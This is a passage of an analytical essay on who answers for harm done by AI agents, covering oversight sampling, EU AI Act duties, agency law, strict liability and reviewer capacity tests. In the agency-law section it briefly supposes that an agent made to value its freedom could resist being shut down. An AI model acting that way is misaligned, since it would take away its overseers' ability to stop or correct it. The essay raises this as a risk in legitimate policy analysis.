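Blame can also be spread across so many people that nobody answers for the harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the "problem of many hands", and also used the Therac-25 as an example. Many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine, which made it hard to establish what any one of them was responsible for.

Suppose an agent pays $10,000 to a fraudster. Five parties could each truthfully explain their part in it. The overseer approved the payment because the automated check hadn't flagged it. The engineer who set the check's threshold expected overseers to catch whatever it missed. The manager had approved a procedure with two safeguards. The agent's supplier had warned that the agent could make mistakes. The developer of the underlying model had never heard of this use.

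If the five split the loss equally, each would pay $2,000, or 20 percent of the loss. That is well below the 43 percent at which careful review paid for itself in the earlier example. Courts in many countries can avoid this problem by letting the victim claim the full amount from any one responsible party, but the victim still has to find those responsible. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that companies that make the tools agents use often fall outside the main categories of EU law, even though those tools determine much of what an agent can do.

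Both failures can happen at once. A company might satisfy the press by dismissing the overseer, while the engineer, the manager and the suppliers continue as before. The same kind of payment could then go through again under another overseer's name.

### Signatures from people with nothing at stake

Suppose a landlord uses an agent to decide which repair requests to refuse, and pays contractors $2 for each decision they review. A tenant whose heating is broken gets a refusal and complains. The landlord can produce a contractor's approval as proof that a person reviewed the decision. The contractor keeps the $2, and the tenant, who had no say in choosing the agent or the reviewer, is left without heating.

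The approval makes it easier for everyone to avoid responsibility, because it adds one more person to blame. It can also create a moral crumple zone. If the case attracts attention, the landlord can replace the contractor without changing the agent. Until then, the contractor had no reason to object to the pace of work. A building manager who had to face tenants who were cold every day would have had a reason to complain much earlier.

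Tenants would have more of a say if they could appeal to someone with the authority to reverse a refusal. The number of successful appeals would also show the landlord how often the reviewers were wrong, which the approval log can't show.

Someone could reply that people with no stake in a decision are more credible witnesses. For similar reasons, courts don't let judges hear cases in which they have a financial interest. If the building manager approved a bad refusal to protect the repair budget, they might hide it, whereas a contractor who loses nothing by admitting a mistake can be frank. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them.

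This is a good reason to choose disinterested people to investigate what went wrong, but a weaker reason to have them approve actions. A contractor who spent 20 seconds on a refusal saw too little to testify to much more than clicking a button. A contractor who hopes for more work from the landlord also has a reason to say what the landlord wants to hear. It may therefore be best for someone who will live with the result to review each decision, and for an independent person to investigate complaints.

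### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. Its rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement, or as safety components of certain products. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most agents aren't automatically high-risk, so these rules may not cover an agent that writes code or pays invoices.

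The oversight rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to prepare and the European standards body more time to write the technical standards. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the body's members come largely from industry.

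The European Commission's *Article 14* will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control.

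The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, report serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, deployers must tell those people about its use. A rejected job applicant would then at least know to ask about the AI's role. The tenant probably wouldn't benefit, because repair requests aren't among the high-risk uses.

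*Regulating AI Agents* argues that these duties leave a gap, because providers have to specify oversight measures but deployers don't clearly have to carry them out. This may be too pessimistic. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and refers to their freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures, which suggests that they have to implement them. Courts will have to settle the question.

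Even on the stricter reading, neither article sets a minimum for the share of actions reviewed, the detection rate or the time per review. Huang adds that Article 14 doesn't specify whether people must oversee an agent's individual steps or their combined outcome. A company that samples 1 percent of actions might therefore comply. An overseer with 51 seconds per action could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the company could answer that it provided training and a stop button.

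Organisations would mainly have to appoint qualified overseers, give them real authority and keep records that others can examine. Overseers would have grounds to demand training and the power to stop a system. The two articles place their duties on organisations and don't make employees personally liable, but they also don't prevent an employer from scapegoating an overseer. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, people harmed by an AI system can't sue under the Act itself, though they may be able to use other laws.

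### Agency law and negligence

Long before AI, the law of agency dealt with people, such as brokers and company directors, who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Principals can supervise their agents, dismiss them or seek penalties for disloyalty. Kolt argues that these remedies work poorly for AI agents. Programming an agent to care about its own money could create conflicts of interest with its principal, and making it value its freedom could give it a reason to resist being shut down.

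Better monitoring can't solve this by itself, because it reveals problems without penalising anyone. Kolt also cites legal scholars who see a basic difficulty in having people monitor systems that are supposed to outperform them. Kolt therefore recommends combining liability with better records, including identifiers that show when an agent was involved and logs of what it did. These records would make it harder for an organisation to deny its part in an outcome. Overseers could use them to show how little time they had or what information the screen left out, but the records would also show if an overseer never opened the file.

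Kolt leaves open who should pay, but existing US law offers several possibilities. Gabison and Xian write that a company could be liable for carelessly choosing an unsuitable agent, as well as for supervising one negligently. Under *vicarious liability*, a company may also have to pay for wrongs that someone commits while working for it, even if the company was careful. This rule normally covers employees but not independent contractors, and it is unsettled how far courts will extend it to AI agents. A victim might instead treat the agent as a defective product and sue any company in its supply chain.

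One way to choose among these parties is to put the cost on whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. With the overseers who had 51 seconds per action, that is probably the company, which could redistribute the reviews at almost no cost. In the Replit case, it is probably the supplier, which can build binding restrictions into its product far more easily than each customer could. The same is probably true of OpenClaw's developers, because most users lack the skill or time to modify the software, even though it is open source. Gabison and Xian warn that suppliers can't anticipate every use of their agents, so they also want suppliers and users to divide the risk by contract once the law makes clear who is liable.

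Recent US cases are testing how far responsibility extends beyond the company that uses an AI system. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling that allowed a claim against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an employer's agent. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

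### Making the deploying organisation pay

Lawmakers could make deployers *strictly liable*, which means they would have to pay for the harm their agents do even if they had been careful. Suppose each bad action in the example of 120,000 actions a day costs outsiders $100. With ten overseers reviewing a random 1 percent, about 119 bad actions get through, and the company would owe about $11,900 a day. Under a negligence rule, it might owe nothing if a court found its sampling reasonable.

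Strict liability wouldn't necessarily lead to more human review. An extra overseer who reviews 120 random actions a day would catch a bad one about every ten days and save the company less than $10 a day. The automated check described earlier, which sends the riskiest 1 percent of actions to the same ten overseers, would save about $6,600 a day. The company could also save money by using agents only where their work is worth more than the damage they do. Strict liability would let the company choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, as long as victims can prove their losses and the company can afford to pay them.

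Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability as an open question. They worry that companies would avoid using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They propose an official registry that would link each agent to an identified person or organisation and allow the agent's authority to be revoked. The registry would help a victim find out whom to sue, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had reviewed the agent's action. They also argue that company directors already have a duty to inform themselves about the risks of agents, including those that employees use without approval.

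Strict liability would help individual overseers because a victim wouldn't need to prove that any particular person was careless. But the deployer could still dismiss an overseer to show that it had acted, or try to recover its losses from a contractor. Lawmakers could bar deployers from passing these losses on to overseers who had followed the deployer's procedures.

### Requiring proof of review capacity

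A regulator could instead require any organisation that relies on human review to prove that its reviewers have enough time for it. The test could be Naito's capacity condition, which requires that reviewing take no more time than the reviewers have. Naito devised it for institutions such as patent offices, but a regulator could also apply it to a company that runs its own agents.

The ten overseers together have 3,600 minutes a day. Reviewing all 120,000 actions at three minutes each would take 360,000 minutes, so the company couldn't claim that people review everything. It would have to reduce the number of actions, hire more people or disclose that most actions go through without human review. It also couldn't count an action as reviewed if an overseer approved it merely because software had cleared it. Naito argues that if nobody has verified the software, such an approval "certifies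 what has not been reviewed".

A company could cheat by claiming that each review needs less time than it does. At 1.8 seconds per action, the ten overseers could nominally review all 120,000. The regulator would need evidence that people can catch bad actions in the time allowed, which the company could provide by planting bad actions and checking whether the overseers catch them. Nobody has yet calibrated the capacity condition, so a regulator would have to start with rough estimates for each type of work.

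The test should apply to each person as well as to the whole team. The team in which two overseers did 420 reviews each passes as a whole, because its 1,200 reviews take exactly the 3,600 minutes it has. But each of those two would need 1,260 minutes and has only 360.

A capacity rule wouldn't compensate anyone for harm, so it could only supplement liability. Its main benefit for overseers would be an official limit they could point to when a manager asked them to work faster. They also couldn't blame their workload if they had three minutes to review a payment and approved it without opening the invoice.
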